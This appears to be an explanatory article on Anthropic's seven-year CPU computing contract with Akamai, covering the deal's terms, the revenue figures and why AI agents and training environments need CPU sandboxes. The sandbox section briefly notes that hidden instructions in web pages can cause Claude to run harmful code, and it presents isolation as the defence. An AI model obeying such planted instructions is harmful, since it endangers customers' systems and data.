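# Anthropic's $11.6 billion CPU computing contract with Akamai

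## The two companies and the agreements between them

On 24 September 2026 Akamai Technologies, a US company that sells internet security, content delivery and cloud computing, announced that the AI developer Anthropic had committed to buy about $11.6 billion of computing capacity and related services from it over seven years. The September contract covers work that runs on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, and Akamai will supply the capacity from its own cloud, according to *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026). Anthropic may add up to $9 billion more, and it received a warrant that could make it an Akamai shareholder. This was the companies' second large agreement in under five months. The first, the May contract, is worth $1.8 billion and also runs for seven years.

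### Akamai and Anthropic

Akamai began in 1998 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as an attempt to deliver web pages without congestion. It built a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers in many places that keep copies of web pages, video and software downloads close to the people who request them. A viewer in Madrid can receive a film from a nearby server even if the publisher's own server is on another continent. The network grew to more than 4,000 locations in 130 countries, according to The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years*.

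Akamai now describes itself as a cybersecurity and cloud computing company, and delivery is no longer the largest part of its business. Akamai (2026) reported revenue of $1.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Security brought in $604 million, or 55%. Delivery and some smaller cloud applications brought in $396 million, 6% less than a year earlier. The remaining $99 million, about 9%, came from Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS), which rents out computing, storage and networking. CIS revenue grew by 39% over the year, and Akamai has reported it separately only since the start of 2026. Anthropic's contracts belong to CIS. The $11.6 billion is about two and a half times the revenue that Akamai expects from all its businesses in 2026.

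Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use to write, program and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by May 2026, The Next Web reported, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said then that the company was working as fast as it could to secure more computing capacity. Akamai is one of its many suppliers. Anthropic already ran Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and it was preparing to go public when it signed the September contract, according to KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters report.

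### Processors, rented capacity and commitments

People usually associate AI with graphics processing units (GPUs). A CPU has a fairly small number of powerful cores that can each work through their own varied list of instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that do the same calculation on many numbers at once. When Claude composes a sentence, nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits a GPU or a similar AI chip. But if Claude writes a small program and tests it, the program normally runs on a CPU.

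An AI company can buy such machines or rent them from a cloud provider. The provider buys the servers, installs them in a data center, supplies electricity, cooling and network connections, and replaces what breaks. The customer runs its own software on them remotely and pays for the service. Renting spares the customer a large initial purchase, but the provider has to pay for the servers before it can charge anyone for using them. Nordqvist (2026), in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*, noted that the September contract requires Akamai to commit substantial capital before the revenue reaches its planned level. Akamai estimates that capital at about $5.5 billion.

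The headline figures for both contracts are commitments, meaning spending that the customer has contracted for and that becomes revenue only as the supplier delivers the service. Spread evenly over seven years, $11.6 billion would come to about $1.66 billion a year. Revenue is unlikely to be even, though, and will probably be lower early in the term and higher later, because Akamai still has to buy and install much of the equipment. The September contract was the largest commitment in Akamai's history. Riley reported that the company left its 2026 revenue forecast unchanged when it announced the contract.

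### The May contract

Akamai first disclosed its business with Anthropic on 7 May 2026, without naming the customer. In its first-quarter results, Akamai (2026) announced that a "leading frontier model provider" based in the United States had committed to spend $1.8 billion over seven years on Cloud Infrastructure Services. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so only a handful of companies fitted the description.

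Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified Anthropic the next day. It cited people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because the information was not public. Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai would not go beyond what it had already disclosed. By September, the trade press treated the identification as settled. For example, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*, described the new agreement as an extension of an earlier deal between the two companies.

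Akamai's May release gives the contract's total value, $1.8 billion, and its length, but no price per processor or per hour and no number of machines, so an outsider cannot work out how much computing the money buys. The only rate available is the average, about $257 million a year. The Next Web wrote that this sum would more than double the annual rate of revenue at Akamai's cloud infrastructure business, which appears to be a mistake. That business took in $95 million in the first quarter, or $380 million at a yearly rate, so $257 million would add about two thirds, which is still a very large increase from a single customer.

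Akamai expected the contract's first revenue, about $20 million to $25 million, in the fourth quarter of 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the day of the announcement. Spread evenly, the contract would bring in about $64 million a quarter, so the forecast was 31% to 39% of the average. That could mean Akamai planned to bring the capacity into service in stages or to start partway through the quarter. The forecast amount is about 0.5% of the company's expected revenue of roughly $4.5 billion for the year.

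In March, Akamai (2026) published technical details of a four-year, $200 million contract with another large US technology company, which will use a cluster of several thousand Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in a data center designed for high power density. The May contract is nine times as large, but Akamai's results releases of May and August contain no such detail about its hardware and do not indicate whether the customer wanted CPUs or GPUs.

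The Next Web supposed, from its own reading of Akamai's strengths, that Anthropic wanted to run inference, the use of a finished model to answer users' requests, at sites close to those users. That would suggest GPUs or similar chips, but Akamai had disclosed nothing about the workload. In September, Akamai tied the later contract to Anthropic's growing CPU workloads, which does not establish that the earlier contract was also for CPUs.

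### How the two contracts add up

Anthropic's commitments to Akamai total $13.4 billion if the new contract is separate from the earlier one. They would total $11.6 billion if the new figure included the earlier contract, as sometimes happens when a customer signs a larger contract with the same supplier.

Akamai's running count for the year gives the answer. On 6 August its chief executive and co-founder, Tom Leighton, said that the company had signed numerous customers to multi-year CIS contracts in 2026, "collectively worth over $2.8 billion". Three contracts account for most of the sum:

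| Customer | Term | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the May contract) | 7 years | $1.8 billion |
| A US technology company, for robotics development | 4 years | more than $600 million |
| A US technology company, for a GPU cluster | 4 years | $200 million |

These total about $2.6 billion, which leaves roughly $0.2 billion for everyone else. Riley reported in September that the new contract came on top of the $2.8 billion, and KSL reported the same. The $2.8 billion already includes the $1.8 billion May contract, so if the September contract included it too, that amount would be counted twice.

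The $11.6 billion contract raises Akamai's multi-year cloud commitments for 2026 from more than $2.8 billion to about $14.4 billion. If Bloomberg correctly named Anthropic in May as the customer for the earlier $1.8 billion commitment, Anthropic accounts for about $13.4 billion of that total, or about 93%. All of Akamai's other multi-year cloud customers of 2026 would then account for about $1 billion together. These totals are approximate because they add rounded figures.

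Leighton's figure of $2.8 billion covers contracts with many customers, though Kelly's article can leave the impression that all of it came from the earlier deal with Anthropic. The total of about $20 billion that several reports gave for the September contract includes the further $9 billion, which Anthropic has not committed to spend. Any additional purchases depend on terms that both companies would still have to agree on, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*.

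### Timeline, May to December 2026

Akamai released its most recent results on 5 November. It reported third-quarter revenue of $109 million from Cloud Infrastructure Services, up 34% from a year earlier, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The quarter ended on 30 September, six days after the September contract was announced. Akamai expected its first revenue from Anthropic's May contract in the fourth quarter, which ends on 31 December, so on that schedule the growth through September came from other customers.

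| Date (2026) | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Akamai announces a $1.8 billion, seven-year commitment from an unnamed AI company | Committed |
| 8 May | Bloomberg names Anthropic as the customer | Press report, anonymous sources |
| 6 August | Akamai puts its multi-year cloud contracts for the year at more than $2.8 billion | Committed |
| 24 September | Akamai announces the $11.6 billion, seven-year contract with Anthropic | Committed |
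| October to December | First revenue from the May contract, about $20 million to $25 million | Forecast |
| 5 November | Akamai reports $109 million of third-quarter cloud infrastructure revenue | Delivered, to all customers |

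## What the September contract commits each side to

Akamai must build computing capacity and keep it running, and Anthropic must pay the $11.6 billion if Akamai does. The public terms come mainly from Akamai's press release and a Form 8-K, the report that a US-listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. Akamai's executives added some details on their November earnings call.

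### A master agreement and separate project plans

The deal consists of a master agreement and separate project plans. Companies that expect to do business repeatedly often use this form. They negotiate general matters such as liability and termination once, in the master agreement, and specify in each project plan what the customer is buying, when and at what price. Nordqvist reported from the filing that the project plans have initial seven-year terms. "Initial" suggests that the companies can extend a plan, but Nordqvist gives no terms for an extension.

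According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026), the first part of Anthropic's warrant becomes usable when Anthropic makes its first payment under "Project Plan 3". The number implies at least two other plans. One may be the May contract, in which case both contracts fall under the same master agreement. Neither Nordqvist nor Novaknown says how much each plan is worth, so it is unclear how the $11.6 billion is divided among them.

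Anthropic can end a single plan in some circumstances, so Akamai's risk depends on how the $11.6 billion is divided among plans. If one plan covers the full amount, a single termination could remove all of it, whereas a serious failure in one of several plans might cost Akamai only that plan's share.

### What Anthropic is buying

Public accounts of the purchase give little detail beyond cloud capacity and related services for CPU workloads. Nordqvist and Novaknown both cite the filing, but neither reports a processor model, a number of servers, a location or a price per unit of computing. As with the May contract, an outsider therefore cannot work out how much computing the money buys or compare Akamai's price with another cloud provider's. *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Lincoln, 2026) reports that Akamai's chief financial officer, Ed McGowan, said in November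 that the company had contracted for all the data center space and power the agreement requires. That suggests that much of the equipment will go into newly leased space rather than spare room at Akamai's thousands of existing sites.

The two accounts of the filing leave unclear whether the plans specify particular machines or an amount of computing, which would also matter over such a long term. A server that Akamai installs in 2028 will be seven years old in 2035, and newer processors will probably do the same work with fewer machines and less electricity. Anthropic could be paying for old machines near the end if a plan specifies particular ones, whereas if it specifies an amount of computing, Akamai could replace them with fewer, newer machines and keep the saving.

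### Conditions on Anthropic's payments

The $11.6 billion is not unconditional revenue, as Novaknown cautioned, and the reported conditions mostly concern Akamai's performance.

The project plans are subject to delivery and service availability. Delivery means Akamai has to hand over working capacity. Availability is the share of time that capacity then works, which cloud contracts usually express as a percentage. At 99.9%, a service may be down for almost nine hours a year. The accounts of the filing do not include the percentage in Anthropic's plans or whether a shortfall reduces Anthropic's bill, as it does in many cloud contracts.

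Anthropic can terminate a project plan after a material outage, under conditions that Novaknown mentions but does not list. "Material" normally excludes brief or minor interruptions, and the contract presumably defines how long or widespread an outage must be. Akamai's exposure depends heavily on that definition. If Anthropic came to regret the seven-year purchase, it would have an incentive to call an outage material, and Akamai, with billions of dollars at stake, would have reason to dispute that.

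The master agreement also allows termination for material breaches that remain uncured. Under such a clause, one party notifies the other of a serious failure to perform, and can end the agreement only if the other does not fix it within a set period. Novaknown reports that only Anthropic can leave after an outage, but does not say who can leave after a breach. Such clauses usually protect both sides, and Akamai would need one if Anthropic stopped paying.

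Neither account mentions a right for Anthropic to end the contract simply because it needs less computing than it expected. Some customers negotiate such rights, usually in return for a fee. Such a right in this contract would make the $11.6 billion much less certain, and Akamai would have had good reason to disclose it.

Neither account reports a fixed or minimum payment that Anthropic owes each month or year whether or not it uses the machines. Suppliers who build for one customer often insist on such a payment, in what is called a take-or-pay contract. Akamai's wording suggests that this contract has one. Its investor presentation, as Nordqvist reported it, projected a "contracted run rate", and a rate that Anthropic could lower by switching off servers would hardly be contracted. Most likely, then, Anthropic pays for whatever capacity Akamai has delivered and keeps available, and bears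 the risk of having too little work for it. Akamai bears the risk of failing to deliver, and takes on much of that risk early because it has to buy the equipment first. Novaknown noted that Akamai has authorized a manufacturer to buy about $1.7 billion of memory, and could face storage and disposal costs if the memory isn't used.

### The price adjustment for components not yet ordered

Akamai agreed to the contract before it had bought all the hardware. By November it had secured about 70% of the necessary hardware, memory and other components, McGowan said. The contract includes a price adjustment for components Akamai has not yet ordered, meant to protect its margins if costs rise.

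An invented example shows how such a clause could work. Suppose Akamai plans to spend $100 on equipment, for which Anthropic will pay $210 over seven years. (The actual estimates, $5.5 billion and $11.6 billion, are in about the same proportion.) After Akamai has ordered $70 worth, the price of the remaining $30 worth rises by 20%, bringing the total equipment cost to $106.

| Invented example | Akamai's equipment cost | Anthropic pays |
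|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $100 | $210 |
| Costs rise, no price adjustment | $106 | $210 |
| Costs rise, price covers the extra cost | $106 | $216 |
| Costs rise, price keeps the original ratio to cost | $106 | about $223 |

The last two rows both show ways to "protect margins", but the extra amount Anthropic pays is about twice as large in the last row. Lincoln's summary of the call does not give the formula or specify whether the increase is capped. It also does not specify whether Anthropic would pay more in total or receive less capacity for the same $11.6 billion.

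Anthropic therefore carries at least some of the risk that the remaining components become more expensive. The reported clause covers only rising costs. If components become cheaper and the price stays the same, Akamai keeps the difference, which is $6 in the example if costs fall by 20%. McGowan is not reported to have mentioned a clause that would pass some of that saving to Anthropic.

A later price rise should cost neither side anything on the 70% that Akamai has already secured, provided that the suppliers have fixed their prices. If prices fell, Akamai would have paid more for that equipment than a competitor would pay by then.

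The sums at stake are small relative to the contract. If the 70% is a share of value and applies to the whole $5.5 billion, about $1.65 billion of purchases remained open in November. A 10% rise in their cost would add $165 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's commitment. The exposure shrinks with each order Akamai places.

### The $9 billion expansion

Anthropic may buy a further $9 billion in three steps of $3 billion each. Buying all three would bring the total to $20.6 billion, which has been reported as "about $20 billion" and is more than three quarters above the $11.6 billion Anthropic has committed.

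Each further purchase within the $9 billion is subject to mutually agreed terms, according to Telecompaper, so neither company can force the other to go ahead. Lincoln calls the $9 billion an option, which is a little misleading, because an option normally lets its holder buy on terms already fixed, and the seller cannot refuse. The companies have set the purchases at $3 billion each, and each one would make a further part of the warrant usable. Price, hardware and delivery dates apparently remain to be negotiated.

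This vagueness probably suits both companies. Akamai would have to buy more equipment for each step, and $3 billion of commitments would require about $1.4 billion of capital spending if the proportions of the first purchase held. Fixing a price in 2026 would have exposed it to years of changes in component costs. Anthropic avoids committing before it knows how many CPUs it will need or what other suppliers will charge.

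McGowan said that Akamai's revenue outlook for 2028 assumes no orders from the expansion. If Anthropic took all three steps and each ran for seven years, they would add about $1.3 billion a year to the roughly $1.7 billion a year from the original commitment.

### The delivery and revenue schedule

In the investor presentation that accompanied the September contract, Akamai projected that service would begin in late 2027 and that revenue would increase more fully through 2028, eventually reaching about $1.7 billion a year, according to Nordqvist. Even if Akamai meets that schedule, Anthropic will wait more than a year after signing for its first processors.

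The yearly figure agrees with the contract's seven-year average of $1.66 billion. It also agrees with Akamai's November forecast, reported by Lincoln, that all the contracts it signed in 2026 will bring in about $2.2 billion a year once they reach full capacity, by the end of 2028. At their average rates, the September contract would contribute $1.66 billion, the May contract $0.26 billion, and the two other large contracts about $0.2 billion together. The total is about $2.1 billion, and smaller customers could easily account for the rest.

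The start date is harder to reconcile with Akamai's other forecasts. Akamai expects its CIS business to take in $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2027, with 70% to 75% of it, or $770 million to $975 million, in the second half. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, the business would take in only $218 million in six months. The three large contracts Akamai signed before September would raise that to about $448 million at their average rates, even if none of their revenue was already in the third-quarter figure.

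At least $320 million therefore has to come from other sources. If all of Anthropic's new capacity came into service at once in December 2027, it could bring in at most about $140 million that year. Akamai may expect the capacity to start earlier, or to fill up faster, than "late 2027" suggests. It may also be counting on growth among other customers. McGowan said the company leaves further multibillion-dollar deals out of its forecast but plans to have capacity for deals worth several hundred million dollars.

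### When the seven years begin

The late start makes it unclear when the seven-year term begins. If Anthropic pays about $1.7 billion a year only at full capacity, it would need nearly seven years at that rate to spend $11.6 billion, so any months of lower payments within the term would bring the total below that amount.

The table below compares three possible starting points. It assumes that capacity begins in December 2027, averages half its final level during 2028 and is complete from January 2029. The results are ranges because Akamai's $1.7 billion figure is rounded and could be anything from $1.65 billion to $1.75 billion.

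| The seven years begin | They end | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| At signing, in September 2026 | September 2033 | $8.6 billion to $9.2 billion |
| At first service, in December 2027 | November 2034 | $10.6 billion to $11.2 billion |
| Separately for each batch of capacity, on delivery | Late 2034 to the end of 2035 | $11.6 billion to $12.3 billion |

A term that began at signing does not fit, because Anthropic would have to pay about $2.2 billion a year at full capacity to reach $11.6 billion by September 2033. That is as much as Akamai expects from all of its 2026 contracts together. A separate term for each batch fits best. A single term starting at first service comes close, and would come closer if Akamai filled the capacity quickly in 2028. Under either of the last two readings, Anthropic will still be paying in late 2034, eight years after it signed, and perhaps until the end of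 2035.

Akamai's earlier contracts also suggest that the term depends on delivery. Problems with supplies and with other companies' data centers delayed two of its large cloud deals in 2026, moving about $30 million of revenue from the fourth quarter into 2027. McGowan said the problems had been resolved and the delays would neither reduce the contracts' total revenue nor lead to penalties. If the terms of those contracts had been running since they were signed, a late start would normally have cost Akamai some revenue at the end. Anthropic's September contract may differ, since it has its own delivery conditions and is many times larger.

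Because this contract is so large, delays would also involve much more money. Each month of delay in delivering the full capacity would push back about $140 million of revenue, while Akamai kept paying for the data center space it has already contracted. Leighton compared the 2026 delays to the list of small jobs left at the end of a construction project, and said the 2027 forecast allows for more delays.

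## What an AI company uses CPUs for

Akamai says only that the September contract will help meet Anthropic's "accelerating CPU workload demands", as Kelly reported. Anthropic's documentation and engineering articles describe several products that rely on CPUs, and researchers have measured how much processor time and memory similar products need. Akamai's machines seem most likely to run the code that Claude writes for customers and the environments where models practice tasks during training, but both uses are inferences.

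### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a customer asks Claude to fix a booking program that rejects 29 February. Claude acts as an agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The code runs in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other users' systems.

| Step | What happens | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the request | A server checks the customer's account and records the message | CPU |
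| Making tokens | Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number | CPU |
| Running the model | Claude processes the tokens and produces a command, such as one that opens a file | GPU or similar AI chip |
| Starting a sandbox | A server sets up an isolated environment and copies the customer's files into it | CPU |
| Running code and tests | The sandbox carries out the command and collects the output | CPU |
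| Searching the web | Software fetches pages about an unfamiliar error message | CPU, mostly waiting for other websites |
| Returning the result | Software turns the output into tokens, and Claude processes them | CPU, then GPU |

Claude then edits the file, runs the tests again and continues until they pass. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 7 to 37 rounds per coding task, depending on the set of tasks.

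The harness is an ordinary program that manages the loop by sending text to the model, passing each command to the right tool and bringing back the output. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company separated the harness from the sandbox in its hosted agent service. At first both ran in one container, so every customer had to wait for the container to start, even if the task needed no code. Now the harness requests a sandbox only when Claude needs one. The median wait for Claude's first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. A separate log records every event, so a new harness can take over if the old one crashes.

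Web searches also create some work for the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *程式碼執行工具*, the Chinese edition of its code execution guide, Claude can use code to filter search results before processing them. This uses a little CPU time to save GPU time.

GPU servers have their own CPUs, which usually handle the tokens and keep the GPUs supplied with work, so a company doesn't need a separate CPU contract for those tasks. Rented CPU capacity is more useful for the sandboxes, the harness and the logs, which can run in a different building from the model.

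### How much of the time goes to CPUs

Common language model benchmarks reflect this alternation between GPU and CPU poorly, as *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) points out. A few research groups have therefore timed whole agents.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tests five kinds of agent on two machines. One machine had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The table gives the share of total time that four of the agents spent on CPU tools. The fifth used an outside calculator service and spent most of its time running the model.

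| Agent's task | Work on the CPU | Slower GPU | Faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a 115 GB document collection | Searching the collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry, with heavy molecules | Calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |

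A faster GPU shortens the model's part of a task but doesn't speed up the tools that run on the CPU, so the CPU's share of the time usually rises. If the model takes 60 seconds and the tools take 30, the tools account for a third of the time. If a new GPU halves the model's time, they account for half. The web agent was an exception, perhaps because page-loading times varied so much.

These percentages may be too high for a company like Anthropic. Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and a larger model would normally take longer to produce each reply. Two of the five authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs, but the group published enough detail for others to check the results.

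Choi and colleagues ran their agents' tools on a rented machine with 24 virtual processors. The agents used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, over the internet. Tools took 39% of the time in coding tasks, 62% in answering questions from a document collection and 10.5% in web searches. The coding result is close to the upper figure that Raj and colleagues measured with their slower GPU.

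But a tool can take a long time to run while using little of the processor. Over a whole coding task, the agents in that experiment used only about 22% of one core on average. Web search used 14%, because the machine spent most of its time waiting for other companies' servers. A company that bought CPUs in proportion to the length of its agents' tasks would buy far too many.

The most relevant measurements for Anthropic come from *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software repair tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, powered 33 of the runs, and GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local GPU, powered the other 111. The models accounted for 40–45% of the total time, the tools for 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent for 31–48%. The paper reports that 55–60% of the time goes to work outside the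 model, but more of that time went to startup than to tools.

Most of the startup delay came from how the researchers' container software prepared large files, which a commercial service can avoid. Adwankar, a developer who inspected such machines from the inside, reports in *The box an agent runs in* that the agent program in Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code was running about 6.4 seconds after the machine began to start. Excluding startup, tools averaged 20% of the time with Haiku and 35% with GLM.

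At the low end, *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that running code took about 2% of the total time for agents using three large Chinese models in a light, general-purpose sandbox. Across the experiments, the share ranges from 2% to 89%, so there is no standard number of CPUs that an AI company needs for each GPU. For coding, which is a large part of Claude's work, 20% to 40% looks like a reasonable estimate with current models.

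The CPU's share of the energy is lower for coding than for searching documents. Raj and colleagues measured dynamic energy, the amount a machine uses beyond what it draws when idle, on the system with the faster GPU. The CPU accounted for 61% of it when the agent searched documents, compared with 10–16% when it coded with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128. They calculated the CPU's power by subtracting the GPU's from the whole module's, so the CPU figures probably include some other parts, such as memory. The figures also exclude idle power, which was 140 watts for the CPU and 142 for the GPU, so waiting CPUs still add substantially to a data center's electricity bill.

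### When the GPU waits for the CPU

Claude cannot choose its next edit until the test results arrive, so a GPU that served only one agent would be idle during every test. Commercial services avoid this by sharing each GPU among many customers, which lets the GPU process one customer's request while another's test runs. The GPU runs short of work only when too many tasks are waiting for CPUs at the same time.

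Raj and colleagues created such a jam with their web agent on the machine with 72 CPU cores. Thirteen requests arrived each second, and the system worked on up to 256 at once, which suited the GPU. But the requests needed about three times the available CPU capacity, so they slowed one another down and too few reached the GPU to keep it busy. When the researchers limited the system to 64 requests at once, it completed 1.7 times as many per second.

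In the coding tests, running more tasks at once also slowed work on the CPU more than work on the GPU. When the number of simultaneous tasks doubled from 64 to 128, commands took 94% longer on average on the same CPU, while the model's replies took 6% longer on the GPU.

An operator can limit the queue, as the researchers did, or add CPUs. When Choi and colleagues raised the number of cores available to their coding tools from two to eight, the average task took 47% less time. When they also slowed the model's replies to a third of their normal speed, the extra cores saved only 8% of the time, because fewer tools were running at once. For web search, extra cores made almost no difference, however fast the model replied.

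Faster models therefore make additional CPUs more valuable for coding. Anthropic also has a strong financial reason to avoid a CPU shortage, because a shortage can leave GPUs idle, and an idle GPU wastes much more money than an idle CPU. Renting somewhat more CPU capacity than it expects to need would make sense, though the company has not said it plans this way.

### Sandboxes and the memory they occupy

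Code that Claude writes can contain mistakes, and a web page can include hidden instructions that cause Claude to run harmful code. A sandbox limits the damage to one customer's session. Anthropic also keeps passwords and access tokens outside the sandboxes of its hosted agents, so code running there cannot access them.

Containers are the lightest common form of sandbox. Each container gives a group of programs its own files and resource limits, but all the containers on a server share one kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. A virtual machine is safer because it imitates a complete computer with its own kernel, but it uses more memory and traditionally starts more slowly. Firecracker, the software behind Amazon's Lambda service, creates small virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second. Another program, gVisor, keeps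 containers but puts a substitute kernel between them and the real one.

Claude Code's hosted version uses Firecracker. A developer writing as AprilNEA examined a session from the inside in March and found four virtual processors (vCPUs), 16 GB of memory and 252 GB of disk space (*Anthropic's Hidden Vercel Competitor "Antspace"*, 2026). A vCPU is usually one of the two instruction streams that a physical core can handle at once, so four vCPUs correspond to about two cores.

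Other sandboxes are smaller. In August 2025, Anthropic's *code execution tool*, which lets Claude run short programs during a conversation, gave each container one CPU, 1 GiB of memory and a one-hour lifetime, according to its documentation. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, used sandboxes with four CPUs and 8 GiB, isolated with gVisor. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes up to 18 agents at a time playing puzzle games on one machine with 32 vCPUs and 64 GiB, or about 3.6 GiB per agent when all 18 are running.

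A waiting sandbox needs almost no processor time, so the server can give its core to another sandbox within milliseconds and switch back later. Memory is harder to reassign because it holds the sandbox's running programs and their data, which would be lost if another sandbox overwrote them.

Zheng and colleagues found that each Claude Code container held about 185 MB of memory even when the agent was only waiting for the model. Tests and software installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and sometimes to 4 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. The containers used only 8% to 13% of one CPU core on average.

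A thousand waiting containers of this kind would use 185 GB of memory. Reserving 4 GB for each one in case of a peak would tie up 4,000 GB. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 128 GB could hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserved enough memory for their peaks, which would leave more than 60% of its 24-core processor unused. They concluded that memory, not the processor, limits the number of agents on a server.

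That conclusion depends partly on how they set up the agents, because their containers held the whole Claude Code program. Choi and colleagues put only a command line in each coding container and ran the agent program elsewhere, and those containers averaged between 2 MB and 73 MB of memory. When many requests arrived at once, one set of coding tasks ran out of processor capacity, and another was slowed by a disk that could not write files fast enough. The general-purpose sandboxes in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* also used little memory, about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at their peak, so 512 of them needed only 100 GB. Anthropic also separates the harness from the sandbox, which should save memory in the same way, though the harness still needs some on another machine.

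Operators can also reserve less than the peak and let sandboxes draw on a shared pool for short bursts. If too many bursts coincide, the server has to kill a program. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows the effect of tight limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. When Anthropic stopped containers as soon as they exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure. That rate fell to 2.1% with limits three times as high, and to 0.5% with no limits. Claude also solved more tasks with higher limits or none, partly because it could install large software packages.

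Saving an idle sandbox to disk frees its memory. Anthropic does this with hosted agents when a customer leaves a session idle, according to the company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). Adwankar found that in Claude Code's hosted machines, the host ends the running programs but keeps the disk, then attaches it to a new machine when the customer returns. This works well for a pause of an hour, but less well for the few seconds the model takes to write its next command, because stopping and restarting the programs could take longer than the pause. Sandboxes therefore occupy memory for most of the time an agent spends on a task.

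### Training environments

Reinforcement learning, a training method, requires sandboxes even when no customer is involved. The model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training adjusts the model to make successful actions more likely. For a coding task, the score may depend only on whether the repaired program passes its tests.

Models usually make several attempts at each task so that training can compare good attempts with bad ones. Each attempt needs its own copy of the environment. Otherwise, one attempt might delete a file that another was about to test, making the second attempt's score misleading.

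A hypothetical training run with 500 tasks and 16 attempts at each would need 8,000 sandboxes at once. It would also need a lot of disk space, because each task comes with its own program and supporting software. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of about 4 GB of files per task to create their containers. At that rate, 500 tasks would need about 2,000 GB, not counting copies on other servers.

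Terminal-Bench (2025) released Harbor, a system for running agents in cloud containers, after developers kept asking how to use thousands of containers at once. Harbor supports both testing and reinforcement learning, which need nearly the same equipment. The main difference is that testing leaves the model unchanged.

Slow attempts are a particular problem in training because, in the simplest method, the model changes only after every attempt in a group has finished. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times under the same conditions, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. If these had been three attempts in a training group, the two faster sandboxes would have waited for the slowest, leaving about 27% of the combined sandbox time idle. Developers can instead give a free sandbox the next task at once, but the model then learns from some attempts made by a slightly older version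 of itself.

Training may account for much of Anthropic's demand. The company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its filing to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. These figures cover all computing, and a large part of research is training models on GPUs and similar chips, so they don't show how CPU use is divided.

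AI companies also use CPUs to prepare training data. Software extracts the text from web pages, removes duplicates and filters out unwanted material. Thousands of processors can share this work because each page can be processed mostly independently of the others. Like any large online service, Claude's apps also need servers for routine tasks such as checking passwords, storing conversations and sending bills.

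### What Anthropic has said about its own CPU use

Anthropic has described several products that run customers' work in its own sandboxes. Besides the code execution tool, these include Managed Agents, its hosted service for businesses. Each Managed Agents session has a separate sandbox, which Anthropic provides unless the customer chooses otherwise. Each Claude Code session in the cloud also runs in a cloud environment, where the customer can set network access and startup commands, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

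Anthropic recently moved some of the work done by Cowork, another of its agent products, from customers' computers to the cloud. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) quotes Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explaining the change. The earlier version ran the model in the cloud and everything else in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Users disliked the load on their disks and batteries, and the work stopped when they closed their laptops. The new version gives each session a sandbox in the cloud.

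Anthropic now has to supply processors and memory that its users provided before the change, even if they ask Claude to do the same work. Rieseberg's explanation appeared on 5 October, 11 days after Akamai announced the September contract. The change and the contract may be only loosely connected, because Akamai does not expect to begin service under the contract until late 2027 and Anthropic must already be running Cowork's sandboxes elsewhere.

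Some Managed Agents customers already keep the sandboxes on their own systems, so that their code and files stay there. In November, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a limited trial of a version of Managed Agents that customers run in their own cloud or on their own premises. Large companies with strict security rules are the most likely users, and Anthropic will not need to rent CPUs for their sandboxes.

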